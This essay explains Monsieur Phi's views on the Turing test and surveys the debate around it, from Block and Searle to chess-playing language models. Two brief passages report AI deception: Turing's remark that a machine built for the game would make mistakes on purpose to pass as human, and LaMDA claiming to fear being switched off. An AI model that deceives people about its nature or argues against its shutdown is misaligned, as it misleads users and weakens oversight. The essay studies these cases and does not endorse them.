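# Monsieur Phi (Thibaut Giraud) on the Turing test and the imitation game

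## What is the imitation game, and why does Monsieur Phi discuss it?

In the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to argue about. Later writers treated it as a test of machine intelligence and named it the Turing test. For half a century, the programs entered for the test were easy to identify, and the argument over what a pass would mean stayed hypothetical. That argument now has practical importance because large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, converse fluently on almost any subject.

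Thibaut Giraud is a French philosopher better known as Monsieur Phi, the name of his YouTube channel. His training seems to have been in logic and metaphysics. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four technical articles from 2011 to 2016, none about chatbots, by a Thibaut Giraud who is very probably the same man, though the archive doesn't mention the channel. *Des objets contradictoires sans contradiction* (2011) uses a theory of abstract objects to show how a philosopher can accept a round square as an object and still keep the principle of non-contradiction. The later articles deal with what a formal language commits its users to believing exists.

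His interest in artificial intelligence has since drawn him into a French dispute over whether AI can do philosophy. After taking part in a test in which a human grader marked an AI system's philosophy paper, the essayist Raphaël Enthoven concluded that AI could never do the job. In an interview with the blogger Alexandre Gilbert, the grader recalls that Giraud reexamined the test and showed that AI can frame better philosophical problems than some teachers and students do.

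Giraud sets out his views most fully in *La Parole aux machines* (Grasset, 2025), a 480-page book whose title means roughly "The machines have the floor". Gautier Anselin's review, *Robots parleurs* (*La Vie des idées*, May 2026), quotes the opening thesis: "We have lost the monopoly of language." Giraud then asks how language models work, whether they understand what they say, and whether people can align them with human values. The people he criticizes include Enthoven and Luc Julia, who published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") in 2019.

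This account takes Giraud's views from Anselin's review, which does not mention Turing. It does not draw on any video or passage of the book in which Giraud comments on Turing's 1950 paper, so it attributes Turing's arguments only to Turing. The two men share a subject. According to the blurb for *La parole aux machines* on the bookseller Le Grand J's page, readers can no longer be certain whether a human wrote the words in front of them. Turing's interrogator is in the same position, but has agreed to play the game. Anselin explains that Giraud is also a functionalist, which means he thinks a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material realises it. On that view, a talking machine is a serious candidate for having a mind, and it matters a good deal what its talk can show about whether it has one.

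### The rules

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y, must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. In Turing's example, he answers a question about his hair by describing a shingled cut with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can also say that she is the woman and warn the interrogator to ignore the other player, but this helps little because the man can type the same thing.

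The players' voices would give them away, so they write their answers or, better still, type them. Ideally, they use a teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text along a wire between the two rooms.

Turing then supposed that a machine takes the man's part. He replaced "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The answer depends on the rate of error over many rounds, so a single brilliant conversation would not settle it.

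The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator first requests a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Finally, the interrogator poses a chess problem with three pieces on the board, and the player finds the mate after fifteen seconds. The slow, faulty arithmetic suits a player trying to pass as human. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine that always calculated perfectly would soon be found out, so a program for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

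The interrogator also knows from the start that one of the two players is a machine, which makes the game harder for the machine than it may sound. In the 1960s ordinary people took ELIZA, a very simple conversation program, for something intelligent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* makes clear, they were not questioning it because they suspected it was a program. In Turing's game the interrogator is trying to expose the machine, and the human player does everything possible to help the interrogator.

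### Why a game instead of a definition?

Turing rejected the idea of settling whether machines can think by first defining "machine" and "think". If the words mean what people ordinarily use them to mean, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Elsewhere in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He replaced it with the imitation game, which people can try out and argue about in detail.

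Typing also separates a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

The idea of judging machines by conversation long predates Turing. René Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words, even in response to a physical prompt, but that no machine could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest men can. He reasoned that each mechanism does one thing, so a machine would need an impossible number of them to cope with every situation in life. In *Machines will think*, a doctoral thesis on the imitation game, Gonçalves (2020) argues that Turing accepted Descartes's criterion but rejected his conclusion that no machine could meet it. A digital computer is universal,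 meaning that with enough storage and a suitable program it can do the work of any special-purpose machine. If that is right, the variety of human conversation is no obstacle in principle, and engineers have to find out whether a machine can match it.

Turing therefore restricted the game to digital computers. He still wanted to allow a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because their method was "largely experimental". Such a machine was a remote possibility in 1950, but the description fits today's language models very well.

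### The forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

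The numbers are more modest than the game's reputation suggests. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time still does noticeably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the machine goes undetected in three rounds out of ten. Five minutes of typing is also not long. The 70 per cent figure comes from Turing's forecast, and he did not call it a pass mark. The game as he first described it compares the machine's success with a man's. Later writers have often treated the forecast and this comparison as the same test, and claims that a program has "passed" can depend on which one the claimant means.

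Storage of 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits is 125 megabytes, half of what Turing estimated for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. No program had succeeded by the predicted date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fairly unsubtle questions still exposed every program in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the game, at the end of the century.

### Whom does the machine imitate?

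Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine must imitate. On a literal reading of the opening pages, the machine takes the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman, so it must pretend to be a woman too. The philosopher Susan Sterrett defended this version in 2000 as the better test. An experimenter who followed her would compare how often men deceive the interrogator with how often the machine does. The man and the machine face the same unfamiliar task of working out what somebody unlike themselves would say, and the man can fail at it. Sterrett argued that this contest measures resourcefulness, while the usual version rewards merely resembling humans.

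She may be right about the merits, but Turing's text gives more support to the usual version. A few pages after describing the party game, he restated his question with the machine playing one part, a man playing the other, and no woman. He also assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give, which is an odd strategy for a player posing as a woman, unless "man" means "human being". Most of the later debate concerns a machine that tries to pass for a human of either sex.

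Turing kept changing the set-up. In a 1948 report, which stayed unpublished for twenty years, a weak chess player exchanged moves with another room and had to guess whether the opponent was a second weak player or a person working through a chess program on paper. The last version comes from a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC broadcast in January 1952. In this version, a jury whose members should not be experts on machines replaces the interrogator. They question a single hidden respondent, with no human rival for direct comparison. The respondent is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, so that the jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them.

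Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said at least a hundred years. In his 1950 paper he had forecast fifty years, but for the much easier task of misleading an average interrogator three times in ten over five minutes, rather than holding out against every question a jury could devise.

Gonçalves traces these versions to a running controversy, in which Turing's opponents included Jefferson, the physicist Douglas Hartree and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He concludes that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment. That would explain why Turing left some of the rules open, such as the number of rounds. Anyone who wants to run the game has to make these decisions themselves.

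### What a language model is

Turing did not expect programmers to foresee every question. Gonçalves notes that Turing thought a machine limited to its designer's instructions would lack initiative, and that it would have to learn for itself, somewhat as a child does. Giraud makes a similar contrast central to his book. In the older, "symbolic" approach to AI, as Anselin summarises him, engineers worked out a solution and wrote it down as explicit rules, so each step of the program corresponded to an identifiable instruction. In machine learning, the approach used for language models, they build a system that adjusts itself through examples.

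A large language model is a neural network, a complicated mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, performs a small operation on them and passes on the result. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the next. A model has billions of weights, and one billion of them would take up sixteen times the storage in Turing's forecast if each were stored as sixteen binary digits.

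Engineers set the network's weights by training it on text, not by choosing them by hand. They collect an enormous quantity of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It does this by reducing the negative logarithm of that probability, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Because the correct next token is already in the text, no human has to label anything, and the process can run over far more writing than anyone could read.

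Current models use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive part, attention, calculates how much each earlier word matters to the prediction, even one far back in the text. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program uses them to pick one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Companies then train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers to produce the familiar chat assistant.

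Critics conclude from this procedure that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a system that recombines fragments of text by probability and means nothing by them. Giraud thinks this leaves out the most important part, the representations that researchers have found inside the network. These are patterns of activity that correspond to something in the world or in a task, such as a piece on a chessboard. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider dispute over such systems to long-standing disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

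How a model behaves in conversation depends heavily on its prompt, the text it receives as instructions. Giraud points out that it is very hard to show that a model cannot do something, because nobody can try every prompt and a better one may bring the ability out. He also describes language models as simulators rather than agents. According to Anselin, he means that they produce responses to an input without intentions of their own.

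In the imitation game, the interrogator can always ask "Are you a machine?", and a machine that refused to lie would lose at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Chat assistants usually answer that they are AI systems, so an experimenter who wants one to compete must give it a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. By writing that prompt, the experimenter influences how human the assistant sounds.

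## What would it show if a machine passed?

By definition, a machine that passes the test converses enough like a human for interrogators to confuse the two. People usually want to conclude more, such as that the machine is intelligent, understands what it says, or is even conscious. An argument for one of these conclusions may not support the others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes, one can hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

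Turing predicted that machines would come to play the imitation game well, but scholars disagree about whether he thought this would prove intelligence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he proposed that computers which mislead interrogators often enough can think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that Turing would say only that such a machine had passed, since the game was meant to replace the question of intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a middle position, that a pass would give us good grounds to suppose the machine has intelligence of our kind. This seems the best reading. Turing did call the question of whether machines can think meaningless, but he also spent much of the paper answering people who said they could not, which would be odd if he had no view on the matter.

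Turing said much less about understanding. Rapaport finds only two mentions of it in the paper. In one, Turing compares the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". This suggests that he would accept good answers to probing questions as a sign of understanding in a machine, as examiners do in a student. He never claimed that a pass would prove consciousness, which he discusses as an objection to answer.

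### Sufficient, but not necessary

Turing claimed that passing the test is enough to show intelligence, just as winning a marathon is enough to show that a runner is fit. Most fit people have never won a marathon, and an intelligent being might likewise fail the test, so such a failure is no objection to his claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions creatures that do not share our way of life, or whose languages follow very different conventions. Robert French argued in 1990 that the test detects only "culturally-oriented intelligence". He proposed asking the players to rate invented words as names, and expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" would not suit a breakfast cereal while "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear. Even if every machine failed such questions, failing them would show only that the machine had not lived among us. A machine that passed would still be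 intelligent, because culturally oriented intelligence is a kind of intelligence.

Turing's talk of percentages and average interrogators fits better with treating a pass as evidence of intelligence than with some philosophers' view that passing logically guarantees it. The philosopher James Moor called this evidence inductive, meaning that it can give good reason for a belief and still be outweighed later. For example, everyone would withdraw the verdict if they learned that a person had been operating the machine by remote control.

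Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might also get through a conversation by luck. Repeating the test makes this much less likely. If luck alone lets a program fool an interrogator three times in ten, it will fool ten independent interrogators in a row about six times in a million (0.3<sup>10</sup>). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that longer rounds and more skilful players make success more impressive. But these measures don't rule out a machine that succeeds reliably by a method unrelated to intelligence.

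### How Giraud gets from behaviour to understanding

Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects, much as a doorstop is whatever keeps a door open, whether a wedge of wood or an old dictionary. Suppose that understanding the sentence "The pan is hot" means being in a state that the sentence causes, that combines with other beliefs (hot pans burn, there is a cloth by the stove), and that leads to sensible behaviour, such as warning a child. Then anything in a state with those causes and effects understands the sentence, even if it is made of silicon.

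This gives Giraud a way to argue from what a system does to what it understands. If the system answers well across a wide range of questions, the best explanation may be that it has internal states that work together the way beliefs do. Functionalism implies that a system with such states understands.

But the explanation can be wrong. Anselin cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau, who warns of a "metonymic trap" in which we credit the machine with an intelligence that lies in what we do with its output. Functionalism also requires more than good output. In Anselin's account, a computer could in principle have mental states comparable to ours if it reproduced the functional organisation of a brain. That organisation includes the relations among internal states, so two systems could produce identical transcripts even though only one of them understands. Under behaviourism, which identifies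 mental states with patterns of outward behaviour, that difference could not exist.

Giraud pays so much attention to the inside of language models because he does not think outward behaviour is enough. He discusses the evidence of internal representations and examines whether the models have structural properties like those that neuroscientists describe in certain theories of consciousness.

### Block's look-up machine

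The American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test by looking up its replies. Its memory holds every sensible conversation of a given length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block said it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". A Harvard blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls this the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour, since the behaviour might just have been memorised.

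A functionalist can agree with Block. In the look-up machine, the entry about a hot pan does not combine with any beliefs about burns or stoves, because the machine has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, suggests that the machine may deserve credit for some level of intelligence because it does at least process information. That seems generous, since by the same standard a searchable telephone directory would be slightly intelligent.

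Nobody could build the machine. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, and the table could leave them out. But even if only one in 10<sup>200</sup> made sense, 10<sup>100</sup> would remain, or 10<sup>20</sup> for every atom.

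Other estimates are larger. In a University of Oxford lecture, the philosopher Peter Millican allows ten exchanges of ten-word sentences, with about 100 choices for each word, and gets 10<sup>400</sup> conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that the table must be exhaustive and cannot rely on a vague set of tricks, so Block's defenders cannot shrink it to a feasible size. He calculates that a table for fifty exchanges would need about 10<sup>22,278</sup> nodes.

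Given these numbers, one particular worry no longer undermines the test as evidence. Any real machine that passes must produce its replies with limited resources, and Millican suggests that this is what we wanted from intelligence all along. He parodies Block's argument by imagining a fifty-line program that plays chess like a grandmaster. According to the parody, such a crude program could not be intelligent, so grandmaster chess is no sign of intelligent play. Millican calls the argument rubbish because the imagined program is absurd.

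Even with these numbers, passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence, because Block's objection needs only a machine that is possible in principle. The numbers also leave open whether some other unintelligent method would fit inside a real computer, a gap that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls serious. A language model with billions of weights is far too small to contain Block's table, so it cannot be conversing by looking up complete conversations, but showing that it understands requires a further argument.

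### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle, another American philosopher, thought no such argument could succeed for any program. He published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980 in response to claims that certain programs, such as those of Roger Schank's team at Yale, literally understood the stories they answered questions about. He later extended it to open conversation.

A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the symbols, follows the rules, and hands back other symbols, which are excellent answers. The people outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker, but the man does not understand a word.

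Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

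Searle also argued more generally that running a program cannot be enough for having a mind. A program handles symbols purely by their form, or syntax, whereas thoughts have meaning, or semantics, and he argued that syntax alone cannot produce semantics. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. If he is right about programs, the version of functionalism that treats the mind as a program is false.

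According to Anselin, Giraud replies that Searle chose the wrong level of description. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the room and the rulebook, and the candidate for understanding Chinese is the whole system. Philosophers call this the systems reply, and Searle described it as perhaps the most common one. Block, who invented the look-up machine, was among the first to give this reply, so he did not think that the Chinese room settled the matter.

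The reply shows that premise 1 is about the system that runs the program, while the evidence for premise 2 is about the man, who is only part of that system. The philosopher and Turing scholar Jack Copeland compares this to arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for hasn't either. But Copeland's point shows only that Searle has not proved his conclusion. To show that the room understands, Giraud needs functionalism to be true and the room to have the right organisation.

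The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that a person in the room simulating a successful program by hand would have to get through 100 million books in 100 seconds. Most people's confidence that nothing in the room understands probably comes from imagining one man with one book instead.

### What if the man memorises the rules?

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and the symbols, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

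Block and the philosopher David Cole both deny that the man would have become the system. They think the case would resemble multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Cole imagines asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would express someone else's memories and opinions, not Searle's, and that person's character would come from the program. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is that person, and we can infer nothing about them from Searle's own ignorance. Copeland adds that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although we could not solve them ourselves.

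The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds this very hard to believe. He imagines the population of India carrying out the program together, and thinks it implausible that a disembodied understanding would arise without affecting anyone's awareness. Cole had already tried to counter that intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. Those neurons would find it just as implausible that together they produced a man who understood English.

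Anselin does not record an answer from Giraud to the memorisation case. The philosopher John Haugeland answers that the man merely implements another mind, so asking him whether he understands is a mistake about levels. This is close to what Giraud says about the original room. On balance, Searle's critics have the stronger argument. Searle concludes that nobody understands because the man doesn't, but that follows only if no second mind could exist in the same head. Cole's argument shows whose understanding it would be, but not that there is any.

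Giraud also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and then retreats to a safer one. They say that a machine will never manage a particular task, and when one does, they appeal to a vague, inexpressible difference between humans and machines. Searle is not guilty of this, because he granted from the start that the machine could answer convincingly.

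### Does understanding need a living body?

Some philosophers concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, but think that a robot could. With cameras, microphones and arms, a computer might learn what words mean as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Functionalists can accept this "robot reply" because they hold that understanding depends on how a system is organised, and the reply only makes the system larger.

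Anselin complains that Giraud leaves out a more radical alternative, the philosopher Michel Bitbol's view that cognition is rooted in a living body. The omission matters because this view challenges the assumption that understanding can be separated from the material that realises it. Giraud could reply that a living body contributes to understanding through what it does, and that a machine might do the same things. He would then have to say which of the body's activities count, and a typed conversation would be a poor test for many of them.

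Anselin also thinks that approaches like Bitbol's highlight a risk in the vocabulary. Engineers call one of the transformer's calculations "attention", and people can easily slip from that technical sense to the ordinary one, in which somebody is paying attention. The word "understanding" carries the same risk.

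## Which objections did Turing answer in advance, and how do they return today?

Critics of language models often repeat doubts that Turing had already heard about the computers of his day. Turing (1950) replied to nine objections: the theological objection, the "heads in the sand" objection, the mathematical objection, the argument from consciousness, arguments from various disabilities, Lady Lovelace's objection, and the arguments from continuity in the nervous system, from informality of behaviour and from extrasensory perception. Today's debate mostly concerns consciousness, the supposed disabilities of machines, and Lovelace's claim that they cannot originate anything.

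### Six objections in brief

According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing rejected this view, but he replied that it restricts God's omnipotence, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation.

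The mathematical objection relies on theorems by Kurt Gödel and Turing, which show that for any digital computer there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. The objector infers that the human mind is superior. Turing replied that nobody has proved the human mind free of such limits, and that beating one machine with such a question does not mean beating all machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an interrogator would need detailed knowledge of the machine's programming to construct such a question.

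Another objection is that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. Turing answered that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. If a continuous machine gave slightly inexact values for pi, a digital one could imitate it by choosing at random among numbers near 3.14. This shows only that a digital machine could do well in the game, so someone who thinks real thought requires continuity will reject the test.

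The argument from informality of behaviour is that humans are not machines because nobody can write rules telling a person what to do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing thought its proponents were confusing rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, with laws of nature, which govern people's bodies whether or not people know them. On extrasensory perception, he considered the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, a belief that has not held up. A telepathic player could beat the machine at guessing the interrogator's cards, so he proposed a "telepathy-proof room".

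### Can a machine feel what it writes?

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who later took part in the BBC discussion, made the argument from consciousness in a 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of what it thought and felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. He granted that a machine could signal grief when its valves fused, but denied that it could feel any.

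Turing replied that if one must be a machine to be sure that it thinks, the same standard applies to people, and only Jefferson can be sure that Jefferson thinks. This is solipsism, which people normally avoid by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing wanted to judge machines by the kind of evidence we already accept from one another.

He imagined an oral examination to show what that evidence might look like. The machine has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner suggests "a spring day" instead. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing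 doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could sustain such a conversation "an easy contrivance", and today's language models can sustain one for as long as the examiner likes.

Turing's reply works much better for thinking than for feeling, so I hesitate to call that a victory for him.

Working out why "a winter's day" would not suit the sonnet is itself thinking about poetry, so the machine's answers directly demonstrate that ability, whereas saying that one is sad does not demonstrate sadness. A language model has also learned from a great deal of writing in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce such statements whether or not it felt anything.

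The problem became public in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations in which the company's chatbot LaMDA claimed to be aware of its own existence and afraid of being switched off. Lemoine believed it, and Google later dismissed him. Hecht (2026), in *IA quelqu’un ?*, recalls that the first versions of ChatGPT told him they had no experiences. They repeated this so insistently that he sometimes suspected the designers had instructed them to, and he later realised how much the answers depended on the way he addressed the program. If the wording of a prompt can produce either a claim or a denial of experience, neither is strong evidence of whether the program has any.

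The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has adapted the objection to LLM chatbots. Toohey (2026) summarises his argument in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. A model given a line announcing a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan will write dialogue for both, and nobody supposes that this creates two conscious men. Chiang thinks the chatbot is still a fictional character when the line instead announces a helpful chatbot and a user, and a human types the user's part. This is a good reason not to rely on what the character says about its feelings. But Shakespeare's Caesar is also fictional, and a conscious person wrote his lines, so a critic needs a separate argument to show that the program writing the chatbot's lines isn't conscious.

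Giraud looks at the program when he compares language models with neuroscientific models of consciousness, though Anselin gives neither the names of those models nor Giraud's verdict. One well-known model of this kind, global workspace theory, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. A transformer has something a little like this, because all its layers read from and add to a shared stream of activations. In other theories, consciousness requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing. While a transformer computes a token, signals pass through its layers in one direction only, although the finished token then returns as input. It is hard to say whether that counts as the kind of loop these theories require.

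This comparison is only as good as the theory of consciousness behind it, and nobody knows which theory is right. Soffer (2026) writes in *L'intelligence artificielle pourrait-elle être consciente?* that some scientists tie consciousness closely to the biological brain, while others think it depends on how the brain processes information, which an artificial system could in principle reproduce. According to the summary of Prosthetic Gods' *Are Chatbots Conscious?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin argues that no single test has ever settled such questions, even for animals, and that evidence about behaviour and mechanisms accumulates slowly. It seems sensible to treat Giraud's comparison as part of that evidence. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before finding out whether a machine could play the game.

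### "A machine will never do X"

In the fifth group of objections Turing considered, people accept everything machines have done so far but claim there is something machines will never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or use words properly. Turing noted that these claims usually come without support, and he suspected that they rest on bad induction. A person sees thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. English children reason the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

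The claim that machines cannot make mistakes rests on a confusion between two kinds of error. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", such as typing a false sentence. A machine in perfect working order can make many errors of conclusion, as language models do when they state falsehoods.

One successful prompt shows that a language model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one, because, as Giraud points out, nobody can try every prompt. Still, if a model fails on 300 prompts drawn at random from a collection, an experimenter can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred prompts in that collection would work (0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05). That helps somebody decide whether to rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model can never do the task, because a skilled user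 does not choose prompts at random. Giraud therefore values benchmarks, standardised tests that measure how well models perform particular tasks and how they improve from one generation to the next.

Chess shows how quickly such a limit can fall. Videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves once convinced many viewers that it could not play. An early forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, reported that with the right prompt it played at a rating of around 1000. According to a correction at the top of the post, another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, consistently makes legal moves when prompted correctly and plays at around 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player. The improvement came from both better prompts and a different model, which gives two reasons to be cautious about inferring a limit from a failure. The prompt may have been wrong, and the next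 model may succeed without a special prompt.

Giraud thinks that when machines overcome a limit like this, some critics commit the motte-and-bailey fallacy. It is named after a medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) that is hard to defend and a fortified mound (the motte) to which the defenders retreat. The critics retreat to the claim that humans and machines differ in some inexpressible way, which no experiment could refute. Turing similarly observed that critics are seldom impressed when somebody describes how a machine could do one of the things on their list, because they find any mechanical method "rather base". He concluded that many of these objections are really versions of the argument from consciousness.

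The charge is fair against anyone who uses the vague claim to defend the definite one, but not against everyone who still sees a difference after a machine succeeds. Jefferson asked for feeling as well as a sonnet from the start, so he wouldn't have to change his position if a machine wrote excellent sonnets. A critic may also honestly give up one claim and keep another.

The failure of past predictions about what machines can't do doesn't show that they will do everything. In *Will AI solve biology?*, the neuroscientist Brette treats it as a fallacy to conclude that AI will solve most of biology because it has solved problems people thought were beyond it. Turing's complaint about induction applies here too. He objected to people concluding from the clumsy machines they had seen that machines could never do certain things, and it is similarly weak to conclude that machines will overcome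 every limit because they have overcome several.

### From Lady Lovelace to the stochastic parrot

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing found the remark in the work of Douglas Hartree, who added that it did not rule out a machine that learns. Turing agreed, and argued that although Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could think for itself, it was a universal computer. If any digital machine could think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it with enough speed and storage.

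One variant of the objection holds that machines can never surprise us. Turing replied that they surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he calculated carelessly. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues found this reply superficial, with some justification, since a programmer's surprise at his own mistake does not mean that the computer has originated anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds in Turing's defence that people originate something in almost every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion. If that is what origination means, the imitation game is a fairly good test of it.

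Turing gave a stronger reply in his discussion of learning machines, where he wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This is true of the engineers who train language models, and they can hardly have ordered the model to carry out steps they do not know.

The stochastic parrot objection survives this reply because it treats the training text, rather than Lovelace's programmer, as the source of what the machine produces. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made the phrase famous in a 2021 paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, so the phrase also recalls Jefferson's complaint about the chance fall of symbols.

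Giraud accepts that a language model calculates probabilities, but he answers the objection by pointing to the model's internal representations. His main example is a model trained on chess games. Anselin describes the experiment without naming it, but the description closely matches Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024).

### The chess experiment

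Karvonen trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million weights, on 16 million games people had played on the website Lichess. He gave them only the written record of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board or the rules, and they learned to predict the next character. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he explains that he had become interested in the chess ability of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and in a study of a model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

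The larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. Karvonen checked 100 of its games and found that by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data, so the model was not repeating games from memory.

He used linear probes to find out whether the model kept track of the pieces. Each square has its own probe, which multiplies the 512 numbers representing the model's activity at a given layer by a table of weights. The result is a probability for each of the square's 13 possible states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). This calculation is too simple to work out the position from the list of moves, so a probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of that computation.

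On games that neither the model nor the probes had seen in training, the best probes identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. This is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because many squares are easy to guess (probes on an untrained network scored 74.7 per cent) and because, with 64 squares on the board, it means about one error every four board positions. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is still very large.

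A probe might, however, pick up information that the model never uses, so Karvonen altered the activations. He chose a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the pattern for "my pawn on c2" while leaving the written moves unchanged. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they would be legal on a board without that piece. Without the alteration, 40.5 per cent of the larger model's moves were legal on that board, and the illegal ones typically moved the missing piece. With the alteration, the model generally moved as though the piece had gone, and 92 per cent of its moves were legal.

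The alteration also blurred the representation of other pawns. But the result is still hard to explain if the model merely strings together familiar sequences of moves, because the sequence it was given had not changed.

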